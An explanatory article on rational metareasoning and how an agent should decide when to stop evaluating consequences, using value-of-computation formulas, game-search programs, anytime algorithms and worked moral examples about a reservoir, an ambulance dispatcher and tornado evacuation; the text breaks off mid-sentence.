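# Rational metareasoning and how far to evaluate the consequences of a moral decision

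## Why is it a problem to decide how far ahead to look?

Rational metareasoning is the study of how an agent with limited time and computing power should choose what to think about and when to stop thinking and act. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists developed it in the second half of the twentieth century. Its central idea is that thinking is itself an action. It uses time and computing power but may improve the choice that follows, so an agent can weigh it like any other action.

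Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that judge an action by its outcomes. Those outcomes lead to others, with no natural end point, so a person, committee or machine that judges this way must decide how far to trace them. That distance, measured in steps or time, is called the horizon or depth of the evaluation.

### What the calculation involves

An evaluation by consequences needs the options open to the agent, the futures that each option might bring about, a probability for each future, and a number for how good or bad that future would be. The agent multiplies the value of every future by its probability and adds up the products for each option. The sum is the option's expected value,

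$$EV(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, v(o),$$

where $a$ is an option and $o$ runs over its possible outcomes. The agent then takes the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a small case with money: an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5 on average, while a two-in-three chance of the loss and a one-in-three chance of the gain is worth nothing. Someone who wants money should prefer the even chance.

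One reason to average is that, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944, anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some number, which economists call utility. Roughly, the conditions are that the person can rank all gambles without going in circles, that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others does not reverse their order. In ethics, utility stands for how good an outcome is for everyone it affects, and moral theories disagree about what should go into it.

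In a moral example with invented figures, a reservoir operator can release water after heavy rain, which will certainly flood 30 homes, or hold it. If the operator holds it, there is a one-in-ten chance that more rain overnight will make the dam overflow and flood 400 homes. The expected number of flooded homes is then 40, so releasing is better. But if the rain comes, the operator could make a hurried release that floods 150 homes instead of 400. This lowers the expected number for holding to 15, so holding is better. The reservoir may still be full when the next storm comes, though. If there is a one-in-ten chance that this floods another 200 homes, the expected number for holding rises by 20 to 35, and releasing is better again.

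| Consequences traced as far as | Release (homes) | Hold (homes) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| the overflow tonight | −30 | −40 | release |
| the operator's response to the rain | −30 | −15 | hold |
| the next storm | −30 | −35 | release |

The verdict reverses twice as the horizon moves out, and nothing in the arithmetic marks the last row as the place to stop.

### Why the agent cannot look at everything

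A short horizon can mislead, but tracing every future to its end quickly becomes infeasible. Suppose an agent has ten options at each step and looks ten steps ahead. It faces $10^{10}$ futures, and a machine that evaluates a million of them each second needs almost three hours. Looking twenty steps ahead would take the same machine about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time. These figures assume that each action has a single known result. If each action had two possible results, looking ten steps ahead would take the original machine about four months.

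Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the reasoning of agents with limited information and computing power, used chess as his standard example. He pointed out that solving the game exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use chess to distinguish two ideals. A perfectly rational agent always does what maximises expected utility at that instant. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate, but in chess it may take $10^{50}$ times too long. An operator who finishes the calculation after the flood is calculatively rational but not perfectly rational.

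Moral problems are no easier. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, applies complexity theory to them. This theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. He assumes the agent has an oracle that returns the value of any action's outcome in one query. Choosing one of $n$ actions then takes about $n$ queries. But actions combine into plans, and the value of a plan need not equal the sum of its actions' values, so the agent has to check all $2^n - 1$ combinations, and more if the order of the actions matters. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 ordered plans, and thirty actions give over a billion combinations.

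The problem is harder without the oracle. Working out exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes and effects is NP-hard. If an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept is true, this means no method can keep the running time manageable as the network grows. Even approximating those probabilities is NP-hard in general. If an agent acts repeatedly in a world it sees only in part, finding its best policy over a finite horizon is at least as hard. Over an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Such an agent may therefore need a cut-off to be sure of reaching an answer, as well as to save time.

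Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but his claim is about exact solutions in the worst case. Small problems stay manageable, as do large ones with a convenient structure, and these may make up most of the decisions a real agent meets. He sets approximate answers aside largely because accepting one means saying how far from the best answer is still acceptable, and that distance might vary greatly from case to case. An agent that approximates therefore still has to decide where to stop, because it has to decide how close is close enough.

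A consequentialist could reply that none of this touches the theory. Expected value may be the standard that makes a choice right without being the method by which anyone should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same line with arithmetic: Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums, and nobody recommends them as a way of teaching children to add. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't help the operator at the reservoir. The operator still needs a method, the method has to end at some point, and a standard that covers only the finished calculation gives no guidance on when to break off an unfinished one. (John Stuart Mill's answer, that people can rely on rules worked out beforehand, shifts most of the deliberation to an earlier date.)

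### What designers do instead

The simplest approach is to look ahead a fixed number of steps. Chess programs have long used policies that limit how far they look ahead, and Russell and Subramanian grant that such policies work in practice, but call them engineering expedients that reveal the lack of a theory. Moral cases are harder because they have no natural unit like the chess move. When the decision affects a town, three steps might mean three hours or three flood seasons, depending on how the designer divided time, so a fixed limit can hide a choice of timescale that nobody defended.

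A fixed time limit avoids the dispute over units. Sometimes circumstances set the limit, as when water will reach the top of a dam at six o'clock and a decision at seven would be useless. Such a deadline is not arbitrary, but it is no reason to use all the available time. If a designer instead picks a number, such as two seconds per decision, a trivial choice gets as much thought as a grave one. The answer may also depend on the processor, because a faster machine can look further ahead in two seconds and, as in the reservoir example, looking further can reverse the answer.

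Simon proposed satisficing, in which an agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets a preset threshold, its aspiration level. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, tested this in a toy moral world of ten situations, where the value of each action was a random whole number between −40 and +40 that the agent could learn only by trying the action. One algorithm tried every action and then kept choosing the best. The satisficing algorithm took the first action with a positive value. Over 300 decisions it was much faster, but it levelled off at merely acceptable values, while the exhaustive algorithm reached the best available.

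Suppose each situation in such a world offers ten actions. A satisficer that takes the first positive one would need about two looks and get about 20 points on average, while the best of the ten would be worth about 33. Whether the extra 13 points justify eight more looks depends on how much the agent loses by each look, which a threshold of zero doesn't take into account. The satisficer's result also depends on the order in which it meets the options, since it would stop at an action worth 1 if that came before one worth 39.

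Simon's followers can partly answer this. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the best aspiration level can be calculated for some problems, so in those cases the threshold is not a matter of taste. They add that this work never grew into a general theory of how a limited agent should reason. The calculation also has to include what is lost by continuing to look, which the threshold alone leaves out.

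### Counting the cost of thought

The British statistician I. J. Good discussed the theory of rational behaviour in a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, the basis of his *Rational Decisions* (1992 reprint). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with observing that rational rules take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in limiting both. In 1971 he distinguished two types of rationality. Type I is the ordinary kind, which maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II, as quoted by Russell and Subramanian, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs."

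In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under the standard theory, a rational agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows, and every digit follows from the definition of π. To meet that standard, the bettor has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. If the prize is €10, a blind guess among ten digits is worth €1 on average and knowing the digit makes the bet worth €10, so the computation adds €9. A type II agent computes the digit if that costs less than €9 and guesses otherwise. The general formula for the value of a computation extends this comparison to steps that might not improve the choice. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he admitted that he could not show it.

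Good's idea requires the agent to think at two levels. It thinks at the object level about which action to take, such as whether to release the water or hold it. It thinks at the meta level about how to conduct that thinking, such as whether to work through the next storm as well or to stop and act on the figures it has. Russell and Subramanian describe a meta-level machine that controls the computations of an object-level machine. In a chess program, the object-level work is to expand positions and pass their scores back to the current move, and the meta-level work is to choose which position to expand next, or to end the search and move.

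The same two writers doubt that anyone can follow Good's prescription exactly, because the meta-level machine also takes time, and choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They judge Good's own meta-level procedure for chess to be simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal. This difficulty seriously limits type II rationality as an ideal. It is less of a problem for a rule that takes little computation and only roughly approximates the ideal, provided there is some reason to prefer that rule to an arbitrary limit.

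### What would make a stopping point non-arbitrary

Type II rationality changes the reason an agent can give for having stopped. "I always stop after ten steps" becomes "another step would have cost more than it was likely to add". The second reason is only as good as the figures behind it. A stopping rule, meaning any rule for when to end deliberation and act, is non-arbitrary if it meets three requirements:

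1. **The cut-off follows from stated inputs.** Two agents that start from the same inputs stop at the same point, and an outsider can retrace why.
2. **Someone can estimate or justify the inputs**, from records, measurement or argument. Otherwise the arbitrariness has merely moved from the cut-off into the numbers that produce it.
3. **The cut-off does not swing with differences in the inputs that nobody can settle.** If reasonable people disagree about an input and have no means of resolving the disagreement, their stopping points should still lie close together.

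A ten-step limit that the designer picked by feel fails the first requirement because it isn't derived from anything. An aspiration level calculated from the spread of the options and the cost of examining one meets the first requirement, and it meets the second if there are records of both quantities. The third is harder to meet, as the bet on π shows. If people's estimates of the cost of computing the digit run from €2 to €5, they will still agree to compute it, since every estimate is below €9. If the estimates run from €5 to €15, some people will compute and others will guess, and neither group can claim that its stopping point is more than a preference unless they find a way to narrow the range.

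People can probably agree on the price of computing time, but moral inputs are harder to settle. Two thoughtful people might differ by a factor of ten on how bad an hour's delay is for someone waiting to be rescued, or on how much a flooded home counts if the flood comes in a hundred years, and no measurement would resolve the disagreement. If a rule turned this difference into a horizon of one day for the first person and a century for the second, it would fail, however exact its formula.

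Meeting the requirements does not guarantee a correct verdict. A reservoir operator might have good records of how often a further look at the weather changes the decision, and a good estimate of what would be lost by taking one, and stop on that basis before considering the next storm. By the figures in the table, the operator would then hold the water, which is worse than releasing it by five homes in expectation, but the decision to stop would still have been a reasoned one.

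## How is the value of one more step of thinking calculated?

Savage's bettor could easily calculate the value of computing the digit, because the computation was certain to produce it. Most steps of thinking are less reliable. A dispatcher who spends another minute on a case may change her mind, but more often she won't. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to value a step whose result the agent cannot know beforehand. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a search through possible moves as a decision, just like a move on the board. Russell and Wefald scored a step by the utility it adds to the agent's final decision, whereas other researchers had used some stand-in for usefulness.

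### A thought that cannot change the action

At any moment the agent has a favourite, the action it would take if it had to stop now. Call it $\alpha$. A computation $S$ changes the agent's estimates of what the actions are worth, and afterwards the favourite is $\alpha_S$, which may be the same action as before. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the chapter of that name in Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, which gives the net value of the computation as

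$$V(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha) - TC(|S|),$$

where $U$ is the utility of an action, $|S|$ is the time the computation takes and $TC$ is the cost of that time.

If the favourite stays the same, the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains. An agent can therefore learn a great deal and gain nothing by it. For example, a dispatcher may discover that the patient she was about to send an ambulance to is twice as ill as she thought, but she will still send it to the same address.

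The utilities of the action the agent chooses after a computation and the action it would have chosen without it must both be estimated from the agent's beliefs after the computation. Suppose an agent values action A at 60 and action B at 50, and a computation lowers its estimate of A to 45, so it switches to B. The agent gains 5, because it would otherwise have taken A. Comparing B with the old estimate of A would wrongly give a loss of 10. If the computation had instead raised the estimate of A to 75, the same error would give a gain of 15, when the actual gain is zero because the agent would have taken A anyway.

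After a computation, the action the agent now prefers is always at least as good, by its revised estimates, as the one it preferred before. So if the agent's estimates correctly average over what it believes, a computation cannot have a negative value, leaving aside the time and other resources it uses.

The formula also assumes that the loss from delay depends on how long the computation takes, not on which action follows. This does little harm in a board game, but it is false for two patients whose conditions worsen at different speeds. The agent then has to include the effect of delay in its estimate for each patient.

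### An ambulance and two patients

The agent has to value a computation before it knows the result, so it averages over the possible results. Suppose a dispatcher has one free ambulance and two patients, A and B, and estimates that sending it to A would do 10 units more good than sending it to B. She can act on that estimate or first consider one more factor, such as how the evening traffic affects the two journeys.

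Her lead $\mu$ is 10. The extra consideration may move it either way, and she knows from past cases that such changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $s$. The distribution of the new lead must be centred on 10, because if she expected the traffic to favour B by 3 units on average, she should already have subtracted those 3 units from the lead.

Call the new lead $L$. If it is positive, she sends the ambulance to A, as she would have done anyway, and the gain is zero. If it is negative, she switches to B and gains $-L$, the margin by which B has turned out to be better. The average gain before costs is therefore

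$$G = \int_{-\infty}^{0} (-l)\,\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{l-\mu}{s}\right) dl,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Substituting $l = \mu + sz$ splits the integral into two parts:

$$G = -\mu \int_{-\infty}^{-\mu/s} \varphi(z)\,dz \;-\; s\int_{-\infty}^{-\mu/s} z\,\varphi(z)\,dz.$$

The first integral is $\Phi(-\mu/s)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-\mu/s$. The second equals $-\varphi(\mu/s)$. So

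$$G = s\,\varphi(\mu/s) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/s).$$

The next table applies this to three values of $s$, with a step cost $c$ of 0.5 units.

| Revision spread $s$ | Chance that she switches | Average gain when she switches | Gross gain $G$ | Net of $c = 0.5$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.9 | 0.04 | −0.46 | stop |
| 10 | 15.9% | 5.3 | 0.83 | +0.33 | continue |
| 20 | 30.9% | 12.8 | 3.96 | +3.46 | continue |

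Doubling the spread from 5 to 10 multiplies the gross gain by about twenty, because the dispatcher switches more often and gains more when she does. She breaks even at a spread of about 8.5. A close choice is not enough to justify more thought. If the patients were exactly tied and the spread were only 1, the step would gain 0.4 units and lose 0.5, so she should pick one and send the ambulance.

The formula also gives a first idea of when people who disagree about its inputs will still stop thinking at the same point. Suppose one dispatcher subtracts 0.005 units from the gross gain for taking the step, and another subtracts 5. If the lead is 30 and the spread is 10, the gross gain is about 0.004, so both stop. If the lead is zero and the spread is 20, it is about 8, so both continue. But if the lead and spread are both 10, it is about 0.83, so the first dispatcher keeps thinking and the second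 sends the ambulance.

### A program that weighed its own search

The dispatcher had only one computation to consider. An agent usually has many, which it could run in any order, and the number of possible sequences grows explosively, as the number of futures does. Russell and Wefald used two simplifications to keep this manageable. A meta-greedy agent compares single next steps rather than whole sequences, and takes the one with the highest value. It calculates that value under the single-step assumption, treating each computation as if it were the last before acting. The ambulance calculation used this assumption too, since the dispatcher was to act as soon as she had thought about the traffic.

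Russell and Wefald used this approach in MGSS\*, a program that plays the board game Othello. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position. It scores the positions at the tips of the tree with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. Expanding a tip means generating the positions that could follow it and scoring those instead.

The program works in a loop, which Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, sets out in two steps. It keeps taking the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost until none has a positive net value, and then it plays the move with the highest expected value. For a position that lies under a rival to the current best move, the expected benefit is

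$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the value of the current best move and $p$ is the probability density of the rival's value after the computation. This is the dispatcher's integral again, for a distribution of any shape.

Most of a game tree is not worth searching. The program assumes that its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so it passes values up the tree by alternately taking minimums and maximums. As a result, many changes in a position's value never reach the top. Russell calls a position irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best. The program can ignore such a position and everything below it. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, skips branches on similar grounds but searches all the rest to a fixed depth, even if one move is already far ahead.

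Russell and Wefald report that MGSS\* soundly beat alpha-beta while expanding significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function. Russell gives position counts for an improved version, MGSS2, which generates the positions after a move one at a time and can stop partway through. Against alpha-beta searching to depth two, each program won 8 games, and MGSS2 generated 9,280 positions while alpha-beta generated 44,866. Against alpha-beta searching to depth six, MGSS2 won 6 games and lost 2, generating 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many.

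The win counts are weak evidence. If two players were equally good, a given one would win 6–2 or better about one time in seven. Russell called the results preliminary, and he had adjusted the cost of time until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent. The better evidence is how few positions MGSS2 needed to do that. But as Frank points out about MGSS\* in *Rational partial state-graph search*, playing better with the same number of positions does not imply playing better with the same computing time. A program that reasons about each expansion makes fewer of them per second.

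Frank also credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled criterion for when to stop searching. Its inputs were measurable, and MGSS\* took its probability distributions from Othello statistics on how a position's score tends to differ from the score of the best position that follows it. An ambulance service could collect the same kind of statistics by recording how far each further check moved the estimates in past cases.

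### Two checks that are worthless separately

Russell and Wefald showed in the same paper that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. A small variation on the ambulance case shows why. A again leads by 10, but the dispatcher now has two checks she can make, and each is equally likely to raise or lower her estimate for B by 8.

After one check, B is either 2 or 18 behind A, so she sends the ambulance to A whatever the result. The gross gain is zero and the check costs 0.5, so a single-step agent stops at once. But if she runs both checks, there is a one-in-four chance that both raise B, which then leads by 6. The expected gain from the pair is $\tfrac14 \times 6 = 1.5$, and the pair costs 1.

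A step of thinking that is worth nothing by itself can be valuable when followed by another. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, models an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives and can run simulations of the damage to each city. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard costs 20. Before any simulation, the chance of such damage is 10%, so leaving people in place costs 2 units on average and the manager evacuates. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%. Staying then costs the same on average as evacuating, so the simulation gains nothing. A second reassuring result lowers the chance to 3.3% and the average cost of staying to 0.67, which saves a third of a unit compared with evacuating. The probability of two reassuring results in a row is 0.855, so running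 both simulations is worth about 0.285 units per city.

Problems arise when the favoured option has a large lead and a single piece of evidence is weak. According to Callaway and colleagues, the meta-greedy policy is optimal when each extra computation improves the decision by less than the previous one, and it deliberates too little otherwise. In the tornado model, the second simulation improves the decision by more than the first. MGSS\* had the same limitation. Frank notes that it had to stop searching once no single expansion could change the move, even if two together might have.

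### Deliberation as a sequence of decisions

To avoid the single-step assumption, the agent has to value a computation by everything it might go on to do afterwards. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, do this by treating the whole deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The states are the results of the computations so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, at a cost of $c$, or stop and receive the estimated value of the action that looks best. If $N$ is the number of computations that a policy $\pi$ ends up running from state $s$, the policy is worth

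$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\right],$$

where $S_N$ is the state in which the agent stops and $\mu_i$ is its estimate of the value of action $i$ there. The best policy maximises this.

For a small problem the agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. If B is 18 behind after the dispatcher's first check, the second check cannot put it ahead, so she should stop. If B is 2 behind, the second check has an even chance of putting it 6 ahead. That is worth 3 units on average, or 2.5 after the cost, so she should run it. The first check costs 0.5 and has an even chance of leading to the state worth 2.5, so its net value is $-0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 2.5 = 0.75$. The best policy is to run the first check, and to run the second only if the first favoured B. Committing to both checks in advance would net only 0.5.

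Hay and colleagues prove that the single-step rule can err only by stopping too early. If the rule recommends another computation, the best policy also computes, because that policy is free to think once more and then act, which in this case beats acting now. A positive single-step value is therefore a sound reason to continue, but a negative one is a weaker reason to stop.

They also show that stopping is certainly the best policy if the single-step rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by computing further. This condition fails for the dispatcher facing two checks, because the rule would continue in the state where B is only 2 behind. It holds if B starts 40 behind with the same two checks, because no combination of results could reduce the gap below 24.

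Hay and colleagues show by example that an agent can't always find the best computation to run first by giving each one a score of its own and picking the highest. In their example, the first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Learning the true value of the first or the second reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the agent does best to look at the first, for a net gain of 0.05, against about 0.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, starting with the second gains 0.2 and starting with the first only about 0.14. The best computation to start with therefore depends on the value of the third option, even though the first two options are the same in both cases.

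### A ceiling on the amount of thinking

Working backwards through every possible deliberation is often infeasible, but the same framework gives a simple limit on how much thinking the best policy does. The limit depends on the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning everything relevant before choosing:

$$VPI = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i,$$

where $U_i$ is the true utility of action $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the present estimate of it. The derivation takes three steps.

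1. The agent can always stop at once and receive $\max_i \mu_i$. The best policy must do at least as well, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_i \mu_i(S_N)] - c\,\mathbb{E}[N] \ge \max_i \mu_i$.
2. No amount of computing lets the agent choose better, on average, than it would if it knew the true utilities. So $\mathbb{E}[\max_i \mu_i(S_N)] \le \mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i]$.
3. Putting the second inequality into the first and rearranging gives $c\,\mathbb{E}[N] \le VPI$, and therefore

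$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{VPI}{c}.$$

In the ambulance case, suppose the dispatcher's total uncertainty about the true lead has a standard deviation of 20. Perfect information would then be worth 3.96 units, as in the last row of the table, so at 0.5 units a step the best policy takes fewer than eight steps on average, however many considerations she could work through. With the two checks, perfect information is worth 1.5 units if nothing else is left to learn, so the best policy can run at most three checks on average, and it actually runs one and a half.

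An agent needs only two numbers to apply this ceiling and can do so without knowing which computations are available or in what order to run them. But the ceiling is inversely proportional to the cost of a step. If one person's estimate of that cost is ten times another's, the first person's ceiling might be 8 steps and the second's 80.

The ceiling also applies only to the average, so a rational agent can sometimes spend more on deciding than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give an example. One option succeeds half the time. The other has a success rate of either one-third or two-thirds, each equally likely, and the agent can simulate it as often as it likes. Success is worth 1. Only the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures affects the agent's beliefs, so whenever the two numbers are equal, its beliefs are the same as at the start.

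If each simulation costs 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. When they are equal, the chance that they will be equal again after two more simulations is four-ninths. (Hay and colleagues print one-third, but the probabilities in their model give four-ninths.) The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, well under the ceiling of about 17. But roughly one time in 650 it runs more than 17, and their total cost then exceeds what perfect information was worth at the start. Continuing is still right, because the cost already incurred can't be recovered and the agent faces the same decision as it did at the beginning. The single-step rule stops after one simulation, because no single further result could lead to a better choice.

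For some problems, the best policy never runs more than a fixed number of simulations. If the unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative has a known success rate of $\lambda$, Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each one. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $c = 0.01$, the limit is 22 simulations. The limit exists because each new result tends to change the average less as results accumulate. After enough simulations, the expected benefit of one more is always less than its cost, which meets the condition for certain stopping.

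### Getting close to the best policy

Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy as a compromise between the single-step rule and the full calculation, both of which have drawbacks. For each action, it calculates the value of running any number of computations about that action alone, while holding the other estimates fixed. Both of the dispatcher's checks concern B, so a blinkered dispatcher finds the value of 0.75 that the single-step rule misses. In a simulated choice among 25 options, with 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of computation costs, the blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy they tried. The single-step rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice, and it made no further progress.

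The blinkered policy works only if each computation is relevant to just one action. A dispatcher who learns that a bridge is closed may have to revise both journey times, and then the policy does not directly apply.

Hay and colleagues also adapted the idea to the board game Go, where no probabilities were available in advance, by using upper limits on the value of further simulations. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose and stop its simulations this way at the first move of each search. It played against Pachi running UCT, a popular method based on the theory of slot-machine gambling. In gambling, every trial has real consequences, whereas simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The gambling theory also assumes that trials go on for ever, so it gives no rule for when to stop. With 10,000 simulations allowed per move on a nine-by-nine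 board, the modified program won 64% of its games. It did best with moderate allowances, where it could save simulations on easy moves for later ones.

The researchers set the penalty for each simulation in those games at one millionth on the program's scale, after trying several values and counting wins. This kind of tuning needs a score, which Go has at the end of every game.

Callaway and colleagues start from the observation that the value of a computation, before its cost, should lie between two quantities that an agent can work out. It should be at least the single-step value, because the agent may stop after one step, and at most the value of perfect information. They add a third quantity, the value of perfect information about only those unknowns that the computation concerns. Their estimate of the value of a computation is a weighted mixture:

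$$\widehat{VOC} = w_1\,VOI_1 + w_2\,VPI + w_3\,VPI_{sub} - w_4\,\text{cost}.$$

Here $VOI_1$ is the single-step value before cost, and $VPI_{sub}$ is the third quantity. The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, because when a computation's value depends on later ones, their costs must be counted too. A learning procedure finds the weights by running many simulated decisions with one set of weights and recording the average payoff after costs. It then uses the results so far to choose the next set to try. Once the weights are chosen, the agent runs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

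In the first test, the agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur, winning 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a points penalty for each. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the best possible policy at every penalty, and on average did 20.3% better than the single-step rule. The researchers also checked which mixture of estimates best matched the true value of a computation. At a penalty of 0.001 per piece of evidence, perfect information had a weight of 0.76. At 0.1 it had no weight, and the single-step value minus the penalty fitted exactly. The single-step rule therefore seems to be adequate when the penalty for thinking is large, as it may be for a dispatcher with a patient who is bleeding, and to go wrong when the penalty is small.

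The second test was to choose among two to five options, and the third was to plan a route through a branching tree where each stop has a hidden reward of 1 or −1. The scores are averages after subtracting a penalty for thinking.

| Test | Best possible | Learned rule | Single-step rule | Thinking as long as allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to five options | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Planning, all tree sizes | not computed | 0.392 | 0.307 | −1.740 |

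The researchers could compute the best policy only for the two smallest tree sizes, because larger trees would have taken much more than six hours. On those two sizes, the learned rule scored 0.367 and the best policy scored 0.373. In the choice among options, a blinkered policy scored 0.656, slightly better than the learned rule. In planning, a version of the blinkered policy that the researchers extended to trees did worse than the learned rule, scoring 0.368.

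The last column of the table matters most for an agent tempted to be thorough. Picking an option at random would score 0.5 in the second test and 0 in the third. The agent that always thought for as long as the limit allowed did worse than that in both.

Callaway and colleagues then returned to the tornado problem. They gave the manager 24 hours and either 10 or 30 cities, with simulations that took between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. The learned rule led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, and its advantage was larger with 30 cities. Choosing a simulation took a few milliseconds, which was negligible compared with running it. This is evidence that the method can improve decisions with lives at stake, though only inside a model whose probabilities the researchers had specified themselves.

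They acknowledge two limits. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the agent must have an exact model of how its own computations change its beliefs. The tornado model also depends on how much worse it is to leave people in a stricken city than to evacuate one needlessly, which no simulation can determine. If that figure were 8 instead of 20, the manager would initially leave people in place, because the expected loss from staying would be 0.8 units against 1 for evacuating. A single alarming simulation would then change the decision, so the first simulation for each city would be worth 0.34 units instead of nothing.

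## When should a computation that improves with time be interrupted?

The learned rule in the tornado problem needed an exact model of how each simulation would change the manager's beliefs. People seldom have such a model, but they may know roughly how good a program's answer tends to be after one minute, two minutes or ten. That is enough to calculate when to stop the program, as long as it has a usable answer ready whenever it stops.

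### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the name "anytime algorithms" for procedures of this kind. In their example, a robot stands beside a conveyor belt on which objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object and react before it reaches the end of the belt. If its method always takes four seconds, it fails when it has only three and gains nothing from having ten. With an anytime algorithm, the robot can stop at any moment and still have some answer, and the answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. It can also suspend the work and resume it with almost no overhead, so it can turn to a more urgent object.

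Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, lists certainty, accuracy and specificity as ways a computation's result can improve. For example, a flood forecast could become more likely to be right, come closer to the true water level, or name streets instead of a district.

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's result after each amount of running time. Researchers usually compile one by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Dean and Boddy distinguish several shapes, including a single jump after a fixed time, a steady rise, and diminishing returns, where each extra second improves the result no more than the one before.

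The shape of the improvement curve matters when several decisions compete for the same thinking time. Suppose an operator has one decision due in four minutes and another due in ten. Dean and Boddy's method, which applies when returns diminish, works back from the last deadline. It gives the final six minutes to the later decision, since only that decision can use them. It then divides the first four minutes into small slices and gives each slice to whichever decision would gain more from it, given the time already allotted to each.

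This fails if a computation gives no useful answer until it finishes. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues describe an agent with two half-finished plans that each need five more minutes of work, when both will be useless in six. An agent that divides its time evenly finishes neither, so it should pick one. They prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, even when the agent knows every deadline.

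### Being told the deadline in advance

Some procedures improve with time only if the amount of time is set beforehand. Zilberstein calls these contract algorithms and contrasts them with interruptible ones, which can give an answer at any moment. An operator who expects to have an hour might spend forty minutes gathering rainfall data and twenty comparing the options. If someone demands a decision after half an hour, she will not have started comparing them.

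An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it with a contract of one minute, then starting afresh with two minutes, then four, then eight, and always keeping the last finished answer. If it is interrupted just before 15 minutes have passed, the four-minute contract has finished but the eight-minute one has not. The agent then has an answer that it could have reached in four minutes, so it has wasted almost three-quarters of its time. The wasted share stays below three-quarters however late the interruption comes.

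Zilberstein calls the fourfold loss of time a small penalty. It is small for an agent tracing consequences with ten options at each step, because the agent loses less than one step of depth. The penalty is larger for an agent whose answer improves in proportion to the time it spends.

### A stopping time from a profile and a price

The profile gives the benefit of running longer. To find a stopping time, the agent also needs the cost of time on the same scale as quality. In many cases the utility of having an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$ splits into two parts,

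$$U(q,t) = U_I(q) - U_C(t),$$

where $U_I$ is what the answer is worth if time is ignored and $U_C$ is the cost of the time. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, define the best fixed running time as the one with the highest expected utility:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i \Pr(q_i \mid t)\, U(q_i, t).$$

Suppose a program plans the evacuation of the homes below a reservoir. Quality is the share of the best possible plan's benefit that the current plan would secure, and the program's expected quality after $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-t/2}$. That gives 0.39 after one minute, 0.63 after two and 0.86 after four. If each minute of delay costs 0.08, the program should stop when one more moment adds exactly what it costs:

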